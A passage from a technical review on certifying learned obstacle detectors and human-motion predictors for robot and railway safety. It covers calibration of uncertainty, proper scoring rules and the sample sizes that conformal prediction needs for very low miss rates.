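| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% → 42% | 0.844 → 0.856 |
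| nuScenes to KITTI | 35% → 55% | 0.749 → 0.905 |

The ranking score rose slightly in rain, but the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain, even though the threshold was chosen to keep it below 10%. A developer who watched only the ranking score would have missed this increase. At the stricter limit of 1%, the share exceeded the limit in all five random splits of the data for only one uncertainty measure, and only after the change from nuScenes to KITTI. That change also involved a different detector and sensor, so it does not isolate the effect of the surroundings.

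Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% limit, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections. The robot cell can't use the study's target directly, because a stop function that rejects a correct detection of a worker misses that worker. The software should instead treat an uncertain detection as a person. Patel and Jung say that a safety argument needs a second target for missed objects, but they did not test one.

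These results count every frame as an independent observation, and on that basis 168 of the 240 comparisons were conclusive. Because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, Patel and Jung also counted each continuous recording as a single observation. Only five comparisons were then conclusive. All five were at the loosest limit, 10%, and none showed a target failing. The evidence that targets fail in rain or at a distance therefore depends on treating frames as independent.

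For a limit of 1%, they calculate that for each condition, testers need at least 299 independent recordings without an error to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings and KITTI's has 45. These standard datasets are too small to demonstrate an error rate of 1%, let alone one in 33 million.

Up to 1,536 of the detections counted as wrong in one KITTI evaluation could be real cars that nobody had labelled. Missing labels can inflate a detector's false-alarm count and reduce its count of misses.

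### Bounding the unseen: the Bremen work on trains

Because direct testing falls so far short, researchers have tried to get more evidence from each test image and to combine several detectors. The most complete attempt for a learned detector is *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), from the University of Bremen and its partners. It studies driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres per hour and must detect obstacles on open track. It sets the limit at 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour (SIL 3), on the grounds that a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train.

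Their basic module has two channels, each with its own camera and computer. One uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. The assessment has five steps:

1. A fault tree lists the ways in which the module can report a clear track when there is an obstacle.
2. Statistical tests estimate the error probability of each channel.
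3. Another test checks whether the two channels err independently.
4. A probabilistic model of the module combines these figures with the failure rates of its other parts.
5. Three such modules vote, and the train brakes unless all three agree.

In the second step, Gleirscher and colleagues group the obstacle images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other while the network's output stays the same. For the conventional channel, a class contains all images for which the program follows the same path. The testers then draw random obstacle images until they have at least one from every known class.

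This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they own every card in a series. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫ [1 − Π(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, integrated from 0 to infinity

If ten classes are equally likely, it takes about 29 draws on average to see each at least once. The testers then assume there is one more, undiscovered class that the network always misclassifies. They keep drawing until such a class would almost certainly have appeared. If it has not, they conclude with a stated confidence that their list is complete.

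*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, December 2023) estimates the probability of an undiscovered class and adds it to the measured probability of missing an obstacle. The total is more cautious than the measured probability alone, and it stays above zero even when a tester finds no misses.

In the third step, an algorithm marks the pixels that determined each channel's output, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically associated. If they are, the developers retrain or restructure the network.

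Gleirscher and colleagues then assume that each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04. If the channels are independent, the module misses it with probability 0.04² = 0.0016. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, one module fails about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, over a thousand times too often. (The first paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, an arithmetical slip that the later report corrects.) For three independent modules, the rate is

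2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than SIL 3 requires, even though the system uses only cameras and each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Peleska and colleagues conclude that such a system can be certified today.

### Testing the assumptions

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the three modules failing independently. To stay within 10⁻⁷ per hour at two demands a day, all three together may miss at most 1.2 in a million obstacles. Each module misses 1,600 in a million. If the other two modules also miss one in 1,300 (about 0.08%) of the obstacles that one module misses, the system exceeds its limit. The machinery standards assume that 2% to 10% of hardware failures are shared. Perception failures can also be shared, because a dark obstacle in a dark cutting is difficult for every camera.

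The pixel test is too indirect to rule this out. Two channels can rely on different parts of a fallen tree to detect it and still both miss it at dusk. Counting how often the channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct, but it would again require a very large test. Showing that three modules jointly miss an obstacle in fewer than 1.2 of every million encounters would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss.

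Testers also need large samples to find undiscovered classes. To be 95% sure of drawing at least one image from a class that makes up one obstacle in a million, they need three million random images. The grouping shows whether the tests have exercised all the network's known behaviour, which an error count does not, but it can't reveal an obstacle missing from the image collection.

The inputs are also assumptions. The Bremen researchers chose 0.04 as an illustrative value above a floor of 0.02, which they took from published error rates. In the later report, railway industry experts judged the fault model's estimates plausible, but nobody measured them on this system. Fog, snow and sandstorms can blind all the cameras at once, and the calculation assumes that at least one channel in a module detects this and raises an alarm. That assumption is reasonable for dense fog but less so for light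 haze that hides only distant obstacles.

EN 50129, the European standard for railway signalling electronics, is also an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy counts there only as a defence against random hardware faults, so multiplying the error rates of two trained models would earn no credit. They propose using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, for the learned part. The work is best read as showing how much redundancy could achieve if the errors were independent.

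### What rail studies have done since

Later work has moved away from proving a very low hourly failure rate for the learned detector. Thomas and Conrad report that safety analyses have arrived at different targets, ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. The safe.trAIn research project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. At Bremen's two demands a day, that is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, more than 8,000 times the limit the Bremen researchers used.

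Part of the reason is that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, according to a 2024 study that Thomas and Conrad cite, because a train often can't stop within the distance the driver can see. A detector that misses one obstacle in a hundred could still improve on that. Simply assuming that drivers make one error in a thousand hours would instead set a demanding standard for the machine.

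Thomas and Conrad expect a single learned component to reach only a low level of integrity, even with careful data work and finely divided tests. For anything higher, they rely on architectural measures, namely conventional checks, dissimilar models and monitoring during operation.

Testers can verify a target of 1% per demand with about 300 independent encounters and no miss. But this target is too loose for the robot cell, where at ten approaches an hour it would allow an average of one missed worker every ten hours.

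## What the spread of a generative motion model measures

Once the detector finds the worker, the motion predictor must forecast where the worker's joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. The fault tree for the example cell allows at most one wrong forecast in 50 million approaches, and a forecast counts as wrong when a joint leaves its prediction set. The predictor's estimate of its own uncertainty therefore matters as much as its best guess.

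When the worker's hand is above the tray, it may go down to straighten a part, stay where it is, or pull back. A model that outputs a single future tends towards the average of these movements, which may be a movement that nobody makes. A stochastic predictor produces many possible futures, called samples, from the same past poses. The spread is how far apart the samples are.

The spread of the model's samples measures probability only if the model produces each movement as often as real workers make it. In that case, one sample in a hundred with the hand in the arm's path means a 1% risk. Many developers neither train their models to match these frequencies nor test whether they do.

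### How a diffusion model produces samples

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. SkeletonDiffusion, which Curreli, Muhle and colleagues (2025) present in *Nonisotropic Gaussian Diffusion for Realistic 3D Human Motion Prediction*, works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses a recorded future movement into a set of numbers y, with a separate group for each body joint.
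2. The training software mixes y with Gaussian noise z. In the standard form of the method, the mixture after step t is y_t = √a_t · y + √(1 − a_t) · z, where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The last mixture is practically pure noise.
3. A network receives y_t, the step number and the past poses, and estimates the original y. Training brings this estimate closer to the recording.
4. To make a forecast, the software starts from fresh noise. The network estimates the clean movement, the software moves part of the way towards it, and the two repeat this until no noise is left. A decoder turns the result into a sequence of poses.
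5. The software repeats step 4 with new noise for each further sample. Curreli and colleagues generate 50 for each past movement.

SkeletonDiffusion follows the standard form, except that its noise is correlated between neighbouring joints, which helps keep the forecast limbs at a constant length.

### Flow models and Gaussian models

A flow model also starts from noise but moves each sample along a path that is ideally straight. During training, the software mixes noise and movement as y_t = (1 − t)z + ty, with t running from 0 to 1. The network v learns the direction from the noise to the movement by minimising the average of

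‖v(y_t, t, past) − (y − z)‖²

*PrediFlow* (Tian, Zheng and Liang, 2025) uses this loss to refine another model's forecasts of how people move while taking apart computers beside a robot. To produce a sample, the software draws z and adds v/S to it S times.

*FlowMoP* (Agrawal, Cheng and Schwing, 2026) draws 100 samples per person with ten steps each, groups them by final pose, and keeps one representative from each of six groups. This selection discards how often each movement was sampled. If 95 samples show the hand pulling back and five show other movements, the 95 may be reduced to one representative among six.

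Other models output a mean and a covariance, which describes the size and direction of the expected errors. *Structured Multitask Gaussian Processes for Probabilistic Full-Body Human Motion Prediction* (Chong, Zhang and Youcef-Toumi, 2026) uses 96 small models, one for each coordinate of the joint rotations. Each model directly calculates a Gaussian distribution over its coordinate for the next two seconds, but converting rotations into positions still requires sampling.

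A Gaussian distribution has a single peak, so to represent a hand that will either go down or pull back, it must cover everything in between. The shape of its tails is also an assumption. If position errors were Gaussian, a sphere with a radius of 4.6 standard deviations would contain a joint with 99.99% probability. Thumm and colleagues note that a learned covariance doesn't satisfy this condition, and they correct the size of their sets with held-out data.

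### What determines the width

The spread depends first on the training data. If every worker in the recordings completed each reach, the model would rarely produce an interrupted one. Ma, Li and Liang (2026) warn in *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction* that their flow model may reduce to the dominant movement pattern when a few movements make up most of the data.

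The loss function affects the spread just as much. Curreli and colleagues generate 50 samples at each training step and update the network using only the sample closest to the recording. This encourages variety, but it does not penalize the model for producing a rare movement in half of its samples.

A likelihood loss does control the width. For a single coordinate with true value y, predicted mean μ and predicted standard deviation σ, it is

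log σ + (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)

The first term penalises a spread that is too large for the error, and the second penalises one that is too small. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. In *Uncertainty-aware Probabilistic 3D Human Motion Forecasting via Invertible Networks*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train their predictor, ProbHMI, with a loss of this form, among other losses. But when they draw samples, they multiply the noise by a factor they choose, so the spread of the output also depends on that factor.

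The number of calculation steps also changes the spread. Ma, Li and Liang measured this on Human3.6M, a collection of motion-capture recordings of people in everyday activities. In the table, the spread is the average distance between pairs of samples, and the error is that of the best of 50 samples.

| Steps | Time, milliseconds | Spread | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.20 | 0.367 |
| 10 | 88 | 3.43 | 0.330 |
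| 20 | 174 | 4.07 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 886 | 4.80 | 0.333 |
| 200 | 1,676 | 4.92 | 0.334 |

In the robot cell, new images arrive every 40 milliseconds, so a developer has a strong reason to use fewer steps. Going from 100 steps to 10 leaves the error practically unchanged but shrinks the spread by 29%. A developer who checked only the error would approve the faster version, and the predicted region around the worker's hand would shrink even though the worker's behavior had not changed.

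*HumanCM* (Liu and Gao, 2025) describes a model trained to produce a sample in one step, whereas comparable diffusion models need 10 to 100. The paper reports only accuracy scores, so its results can't show whether one-step sampling preserves the spread.

### Diversity and best-of-K scores

Researchers usually compare stochastic predictors by two kinds of score. The first, average pairwise distance (APD), measures diversity. For K samples y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᴷ⁾ it is

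APD = 2 ÷ (K(K − 1)) × Σ ‖y⁽ⁱ⁾ − y⁽ʲ⁾‖, summed over all pairs i < j

The recorded future doesn't appear in this formula, so a model can raise its score by scattering its samples. Curreli and colleagues found that even changing the length of a limb during a movement can raise the score. The most diverse model in their comparison on AMASS, a large motion-capture collection, also stretched limbs the most. Its APD was 24.7, against 9.5 for SkeletonDiffusion.

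The second kind takes the sample closest to the recorded future y and ignores the others. The average displacement error over F time steps is

ADE = minimum over k of (1/F) × Σ ‖y_t⁽ᵏ⁾ − y_t‖, summed over t

The final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last time step. Tian and colleagues point out that a model with one accurate sample and many unrealistic ones still gets a low error.

This score can favour a model that predicts the wrong frequencies. Suppose that after a certain pose, workers pull the hand back in 98% of cases and lunge forward in 2%. A faithful model produces lunges in 2% of its samples, and an even-split model produces them in half. When a worker lunges, the faithful model has no lunge among its 50 samples in 36% of cases, while the even-split model almost always has at least one. The even-split model therefore gets the better score, although it overstates the frequency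 of lunges by a factor of 25.

An exaggerated spread isn't automatically safe either, because a model can scatter its samples over many leg positions and never produce a lunge of the hand.

Published results confirm that the best-of-50 error is a poor indicator of the width. In the comparison by Ma, Li and Liang on Human3.6M, DivSamp and HumanMAC have almost the same ADE, 0.370 and 0.369, but their average pairwise distances (APD) are 15.3 and 6.3. The real movements that follow a given past have only one average pairwise distance, so at most one of these models can match it.

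### Proper scores

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. One such rule is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to what happened. In the lunge example, the average is −0.10 for the faithful model and −0.69 for the even-split model. Higher is better, so the faithful model now scores better.

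The energy score needs only samples:

ES = (1/K) × Σ ‖y⁽ᵏ⁾ − y‖ − (1/(2K²)) × Σ Σ ‖y⁽ᵏ⁾ − y⁽ˡ⁾‖

The first term is the average distance between the samples and the true future. The second lowers the score when the samples are spread out, but only enough to give the true distribution the best expected score. Lower scores are better. If the two hand movements end a metre apart and the models draw many samples, the expected score is 0.02 metres for the faithful model and 0.25 metres for the even-split one.

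Likelihood and best-of-50 error can rank models in opposite ways. Chong and colleagues report that their model achieves a higher likelihood than two established predictors, Motron and DLow, at every time step on Human3.6M, but its best-of-50 errors are 13% to 58% higher than those of the best competitor. They attribute the higher errors to training the model for likelihood, since best-of-50 scores favour diverse samples.

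A flow model can calculate likelihoods by tracking how much neighbouring paths diverge between the noise and the movement, whereas a diffusion model usually gives only samples. *SICNav-Diffusion* (Samavi, Lem and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to forecast pedestrians' paths for a mobile robot, so it has to estimate each sample's likelihood afterwards by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every sample and adds the bumps up. The width of the bumps affects the result. When Chong and colleagues fixed the width instead of letting it grow with the spread, the ranking of their model variants changed.

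Proper scores also don't measure how often a joint will leave its prediction set. Agrawal and colleagues report an energy score 23% lower than that of a diffusion model on combined recordings of three people. A forecast can score better than another and still be too narrow, so they also report a ratio of spread to error. The ideal ratio is 0.5, because two samples should on average be as far from each other as each is from the truth. They obtain 0.48, against 0.62 for the diffusion model. This ratio is an average over all movements, calculated from six samples per person, so it can't describe rare events.

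### Testing calibration

The direct test is to count how often the true position falls inside the model's predicted interval. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the samples. If it contains the true position in only 90% of cases, the model is overconfident, and the miss rate is 10%, twice the nominal 5%. The test should include several interval levels, because calibration can differ between them.

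A reliability diagram shows all levels together. *You Only Flow Once* (2026), a paper on estimating body poses from radar, gives the calculation. For each coordinate, the tester determines the share u of samples that lie below the true value. With a calibrated model, u is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The diagram plots the observed share of cases with u ≤ p against p, and a calibrated model gives a straight diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the distance from the diagonal over C levels:

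ECE = √[(1/C) × Σ (P(p_j) − p_j)²]

Here P(p_j) is the observed share at level p_j. The paper uses 100 levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The result therefore contains no information about the outermost 1% on either side, which matters most for a stop function.

Averages can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose 90% of the test movements are quiet standing, with 97% coverage, and 10% are reaching, with 77% coverage. The overall coverage is 95%, but the worker's hand leaves its interval in almost one reach out of four. Testers should therefore report coverage separately for each time horizon, joint and activity. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis* (2026) does this for joints in camera-based measurements of walking, and both the stated uncertainty and the actual error differ clearly from joint to joint.

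The tester must also check whether coverage is counted for single coordinates or for the whole wrist. A stop check requires the whole wrist to be inside its set, but many studies count single coordinates. If the errors in the three directions are independent, all three coordinates of a wrist lie within their 95% intervals in only 86% of cases.

### What recent studies measured

Chong and colleagues give unusually complete coverage figures. They trained on some of the people in Human3.6M and tested on 2,601 excerpts from 59 recordings of two others. At every horizon, the 50% and 80% intervals contained the true coordinates more often than their nominal rates. The 95% intervals contained them more than 95% of the time up to about half a second ahead, but coverage fell to about 93% at two seconds.

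This is encouraging for the robot cell, which has a horizon of 0.4 seconds. But the researchers first removed the movement of the whole body through the room, because that part of the dataset is known to contain errors, so the figures don't show whether the model would anticipate a step towards the arm. The model is also currently too slow for the cell, because it takes about a second to calculate one forecast.

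A smaller test on 40 excerpts compared three models of the right arm. The last column gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the one-dimensional form of the energy score.

| Model of the arm | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval | CRPS, metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate separate | 70.6% | 91.0% | 97.1% | 0.047 |
| Coordinates of each joint linked | 58.6% | 84.2% | 96.0% | 0.090 |
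| Whole arm linked | 49.0% | 79.4% | 95.4% | 0.109 |

The model that links the whole arm is almost perfectly calibrated but has by far the worst score. A forecast can have the right coverage only because its intervals are wide enough to contain its large errors. In the cell, intervals that wide would take away much of the arm's working space. Coverage is therefore informative only when considered together with the width of the intervals.

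Other researchers use the word "calibrated" for weaker evidence. Ma, Li and Liang rank their samples by likelihood and compare this ranking with one by actual error. The discrepancy in ADE is 9.6% on Human3.6M, compared with 12.9% for Motron. This shows that more probable samples tend to be more accurate, but not how often the true movement lies in a given region. *Semantic Belief-State World Model for 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026) infers calibration from a correlation between predicted variance and error, which would be the same if every variance were a hundred times too small.

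Ma, Zhou and colleagues compare ProbHMI's percentiles with how people continued similar past movements, which is closer to a test of frequencies. However, they exclude every case with fewer than 50 such continuations, so the test leaves out unusual movements.

The main published evaluations of several other models include no calibration results. The main comparison for SkeletonDiffusion covers accuracy, diversity and realism but not calibration. Falqueto, Basei and colleagues (2026), in *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested the diffusion model TransFusion on recordings of an industrial assembly task, which is much closer to the robot cell than everyday activities are. Over two seconds, its mean joint error was 101 millimetres, and 5% of errors exceeded 251 millimetres. They don't report whether the model's spread was larger when the error was large.

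### Why samples can't express one in a million

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a problem with very small probabilities. Suppose it draws 50 samples of the position of the worker's hand along one axis. The true position comes from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the values stand in order. It lies outside the range of the samples if it is the lowest or the highest. The probability is

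2 ÷ (K + 1) = 2 ÷ 51 ≈ 3.9%

Even if a designer keeps the arm away from all 50 samples, the hand will therefore still fall outside their range in about one forecast in 25. In three dimensions, with a box around the samples, this can happen up to three times as often.

Reducing it to one in a million along a single axis would take about two million samples. Chong and colleagues' method takes 468 milliseconds to draw and process 2,000 samples. At that rate, two million would take almost eight minutes, but the cell needs a new forecast 25 times a second.

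This limit also applies to a fitted distribution. A Gaussian formula gives a probability at any distance, but at large distances it extrapolates into a region with hardly any data. Suppose the forecast error along one axis has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres in 99% of cases and 20 centimetres in the remaining 1%, when the worker moves suddenly. A single Gaussian with the same overall variance has a standard deviation of 5.4 centimetres. Its 95% interval contains the true position in 95.9% of cases, so it passes an ordinary calibration test. Its interval for a miss rate of one in a million extends 26 centimetres to each side, but the true position lies outside that interval in 0.19% of cases, about 1,900 times the stated rate.

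Only data from the tail can expose such an error. By the rule of three, showing that a set has a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent cases without a miss. The 2,601 excerpts from Human3.6M overlap and come from only two people.

### What a perfect spread leaves out of the risk

Even if the predictor were calibrated at every level, including one in a million, the cell could still be dangerous, because the predictor only works with the poses it receives. If the detector misses the worker, the software draws no prediction set around them, so making the sets larger doesn't help. If the detector puts a joint in the wrong place, the software draws the set around the wrong place.

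Calibration also holds only for behaviour like that in the test data. Ma, Li and Liang acknowledge that people may change how they move in ways that a forecast based on the past few poses does not capture. Agrawal and colleagues show an example from professional football in which two players turn to receive a ball. The model has no information about the ball, and several of its predicted paths lead to the same spot. In the robot cell, a worker could similarly react to a falling screw that the model has no information about.

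The arm influences the worker too. Someone who sees it stop may reach into the tray, and a model given only the worker's poses can't predict this. Tian and colleagues therefore also gave their model the robot's past movement, which improved its accuracy.

Without such information, even the number of samples that end in contact can be misleading. In the football forecasts of Agrawal and colleagues, joints of two players came within 0.3 metres of each other in 1.64% of cases one second ahead, compared with 0.14% in the real matches. The model predicts each player separately, so its samples include many combinations in which the players fail to avoid each other. The count was about twelve times too high in this case, but it could be too low for a worker who reaches in because the arm has stopped.

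The spread also contains no information about hardware faults, how often the worker reaches in, or how badly a contact would injure someone. With the same forecast spread, a finger five centimetres outside its prediction set may get a light touch from a slow, padded arm, or the gripper may crush the finger against the fixture.

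## Correcting the spread with held-out data

Developers can correct a predictor's spread without retraining it. They measure its errors on recordings it has never seen and enlarge the prediction sets until the sets contain the true position often enough. Conformal prediction is a formal version of this procedure with a coverage guarantee. The guarantee holds for any predictor, and the errors need not be Gaussian. But guaranteeing a small error probability requires many calibration cases, and those cases must resemble the ones that occur later in the robot cell.

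### The procedure

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which keeps training and calibration data apart. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps. Applied to the position of the worker's wrist 0.4 seconds ahead, they are:

1. The developers train the predictor on one part of the recordings and then leave it unchanged.
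2. They run it on the other part, the n calibration cases, and give each case a score for how badly the forecast fits what the worker did. The simplest score is the distance between the forecast and the true position.
3. They choose an error level α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold q.
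4. For each new forecast, the prediction set contains every position whose score would be at most q. With the distance as the score, the set is a sphere of radius q around the forecast.

If the developers divide each distance by the standard deviation σ that the model predicts for that case, the radius becomes q × σ. The sphere is therefore larger when the predicted uncertainty is higher.

During calibration in the robot cell, the predictor should take the detector's poses as input, while a separate measuring system supplies the true positions. The scores then include both the detector's position errors and the forecast's errors.

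### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee is

P(true position lies in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The correction requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent cases from the same distribution satisfy this condition.

Under exchangeability and with no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 when sorted with the n calibration scores. It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Whenever it is, the set contains the true position.

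This argument holds regardless of the predictor's quality. A poor predictor makes large errors on the calibration cases, so its prediction sets are large.

### An example with 19 errors

Suppose the developers have 19 calibration cases and want 90% coverage. The errors are invented for illustration.

| Worker | σ stated by the model | Errors, centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1 cm | 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 |
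| Reaching | 4 cm | 2.0, 3.2, 4.4, 5.2, 6.0, 7.6, 9.2 |

The threshold is the 18th smallest score, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. With plain distance as the score, the threshold is 7.6 centimetres, so every sphere gets this radius. That is three times the radius needed to cover the worker's largest movement while standing still. The one error larger than 7.6 centimetres occurred during a reach.

Dividing by σ leaves the scores for standing unchanged and gives scores from 0.5 to 2.3 for reaching. The 18th smallest score is now 2.3, so the radius is 2.3 centimetres when the worker stands still and 9.2 when the worker reaches. The spheres again contain 18 of the 19 true positions, but their average volume is a third smaller. For a standing worker the volume is 36 times smaller, so the arm can use most of the space it previously had to avoid.

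Only the relative sizes of the σ values matter. If the model output a tenth of each σ, every score and the threshold would be ten times larger, and the spheres would stay the same. The method therefore fully corrects a spread that is too narrow by the same factor everywhere, but it can't correct one that is too narrow only for some movements. If the model predicts too small a σ before lunges, the threshold has to rise for all movements to compensate.

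Any later change that affects the σ values, such as using fewer sampling steps, requires a new calibration.

### The price of small error probabilities

With the same 19 errors, 95% coverage requires the 19th score, which is the largest. For 96%, k is 20, and because there is no 20th score, the method sets the threshold to infinity. The smallest usable error level is 1 ÷ (n + 1). The table applies this limit, assuming that each approach by a worker supplies one independent case.

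| Error level | Calibration cases needed | Hours at ten approaches an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 100,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 49,999,999 | 5 million |

The last row is the rate of wrong forecasts that the fault tree allows, one in 50 million approaches. Conformal prediction doesn't avoid the amount of testing that such a low rate requires.

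A hand can move only a finite distance in 0.4 seconds, so in practice the designer would replace an infinite set with the fixed-speed one, a sphere with a radius of 0.80 metres at 2.0 metres per second. At error levels that the data can't support, the learned forecast therefore gives the arm no more space than the fixed-speed set does.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, try to get finite sets from fewer cases by extrapolating. They take the scores S above a high value u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values:

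P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × [1 + ξ(y − u) ÷ s]^(−1/ξ)

Here s is a scale and ξ describes how slowly large scores become rarer. The threshold is the upper end of a confidence interval for the required quantile, a more cautious choice than the best estimate.

The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and error levels from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁵. The most cautious variant reached the target coverage in all but one scenario, where it fell slightly short at 10⁻⁵ with a learned base model. With only 1,000 cases and an error level of 10⁻⁵, the calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of the repetitions. In a test on the river Aare in Bern, ten years of calibration data gave finite flood limits at 99.99%, and these met the target over the next 38 years. This test is weak because only 1.4 exceedances were expected at that level in the whole period.

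The extrapolation assumes that the rarest errors follow the same pattern as large but less rare ones. Even if they do, the coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of ever more data, according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026). In the cell, errors measured during calm reaching may be a poor guide to the errors that occur when a worker lunges after a falling part. A designer could use the method to choose a sensible margin, but it would be weak support for a claimed miss rate.

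### Coverage with the calibration set at hand

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected, but the machine runs with only one of them. For a given set of independent cases, the coverage follows a Beta distribution, as Pasche and colleagues explain:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. For the 19 errors and α = 10%, the distribution is Beta(18, 2). Average coverage is 90%, but one calibration set in twenty gives a true miss rate above 22.6%.

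*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that only the error level and the number of calibration cases determine this distribution. Developers can therefore plan the size of the calibration set before they have a model. For an error level of 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Calibration cases | Scores above the threshold | Miss rate exceeded by one set in twenty |
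|---|---|---|
| 9,999 | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 99,999 | 9 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 999,999 | 99 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

With the minimum of 9,999 cases, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above the target. To be 95% sure that it is below the target, the developers can use the largest of about 30,000 scores as the threshold. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure-free test. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution in this way to find the calibration size for a stated confidence. An assessor should ask for the stronger statement, because the worker is exposed to the miss rate of the installed system.

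### One joint, a whole movement, a particular situation

"99.99% coverage" can refer to a single joint at a single time step, a whole forecast movement, or each situation the worker may be in. These meanings correspond to very different levels of safety.

A forecast of 13 joints over ten time steps has 130 spheres. If each sphere misses its joint with probability 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one miss ranges from 0.01%, if all the spheres miss together, to 1.3%, if no two ever miss in the same forecast. It is 1.29% if the misses are independent. Thumm and colleagues found that their sets missed single joints in 160 cases per million but missed at least one joint in 1.3% of whole movements, about 80 times as often. The stop check needs the whole-movement rate because the robot arm can hit any body part at any moment before it stops.

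To cover the whole movement, developers can divide the error level among the 130 spheres. For a total of 10⁻⁴, each sphere gets 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, which requires 1.3 million calibration cases. They can instead score each movement by its largest scaled error over all the spheres and use a single threshold, which requires only 9,999 cases. But the worst joint then determines the size of every sphere, and when Thumm and colleagues tried this, the median volume rose by a factor of 4.6.

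Other methods avoid assuming the worst case about how errors at different steps occur together. One uses a copula, a function that describes this dependence. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) uses optimisation to find a joint region for a whole time series.

Coverage of the whole movement is still an average over workers and situations. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this marginal coverage and contrasts it with conditional coverage, which must reach 1 − α for every input. If lunges make up 1% of all movements and account for all the misses, then at 99.99% marginal coverage the worker is still outside the set in one lunge in a hundred.

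Pasche and colleagues note that conditional coverage is generally impossible to guarantee without further assumptions. The exact same pose history practically never occurs twice, so it has no calibration cases.

*Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) reports a test with a marble in a labyrinth and a coverage target of 90%. Three methods met the target on average but covered only 76% to 84% of the marble's positions when it rolled freely. Needlessly large prediction sets at edges and corners raised their averages. The paper's own method distinguishes between free movement, edge contact and corner contact, and it reached 90% in free movement too.

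In the cell, the developers could similarly calibrate a separate threshold for each posture, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The guarantee then holds for each posture, provided that the software can recognise the posture before the movement. But each posture needs its own calibration cases. If workers kneel in 2% of approaches, collecting 9,999 kneeling cases in ordinary production takes about 500,000 approaches.

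### Experiments with moving people

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues used conformal sets to steer a vehicle around pedestrians. They allowed a 5% chance that a pedestrian would leave the sets at some point during a run. In a simulation with three pedestrians, they divided the 5% equally among 20 time steps, giving each step 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration cases, the threshold for each step was the 1,996th smallest error. All the pedestrians stayed inside their sets in 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%. Dividing the 5% this way was cautious here, probably because errors at successive steps tend to occur together.

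Lindemann and colleagues then simulated a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians, using 1,500 calibration cases. The car violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs. The upper 95% confidence limit for the violation rate is 4.7%, just within the allowed 5%. But the experiment isn't a strict test of the guarantee, because they calibrated for 30 time steps although each run had 60, chose the smallest of several thresholds, and let the controller break the distance rule, with a penalty, when it found no other path.

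The pedestrians in this work are modelled as points on a plane, and the car is given their exact positions. A 5% error level is also far too high for the robot cell, because at ten approaches an hour it would allow one wrong forecast every two hours.

More recent work covers complete body poses. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, add an uncertainty estimate to a fast predictor that outputs a single future. They multiply the predicted variance by

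κ = 1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ

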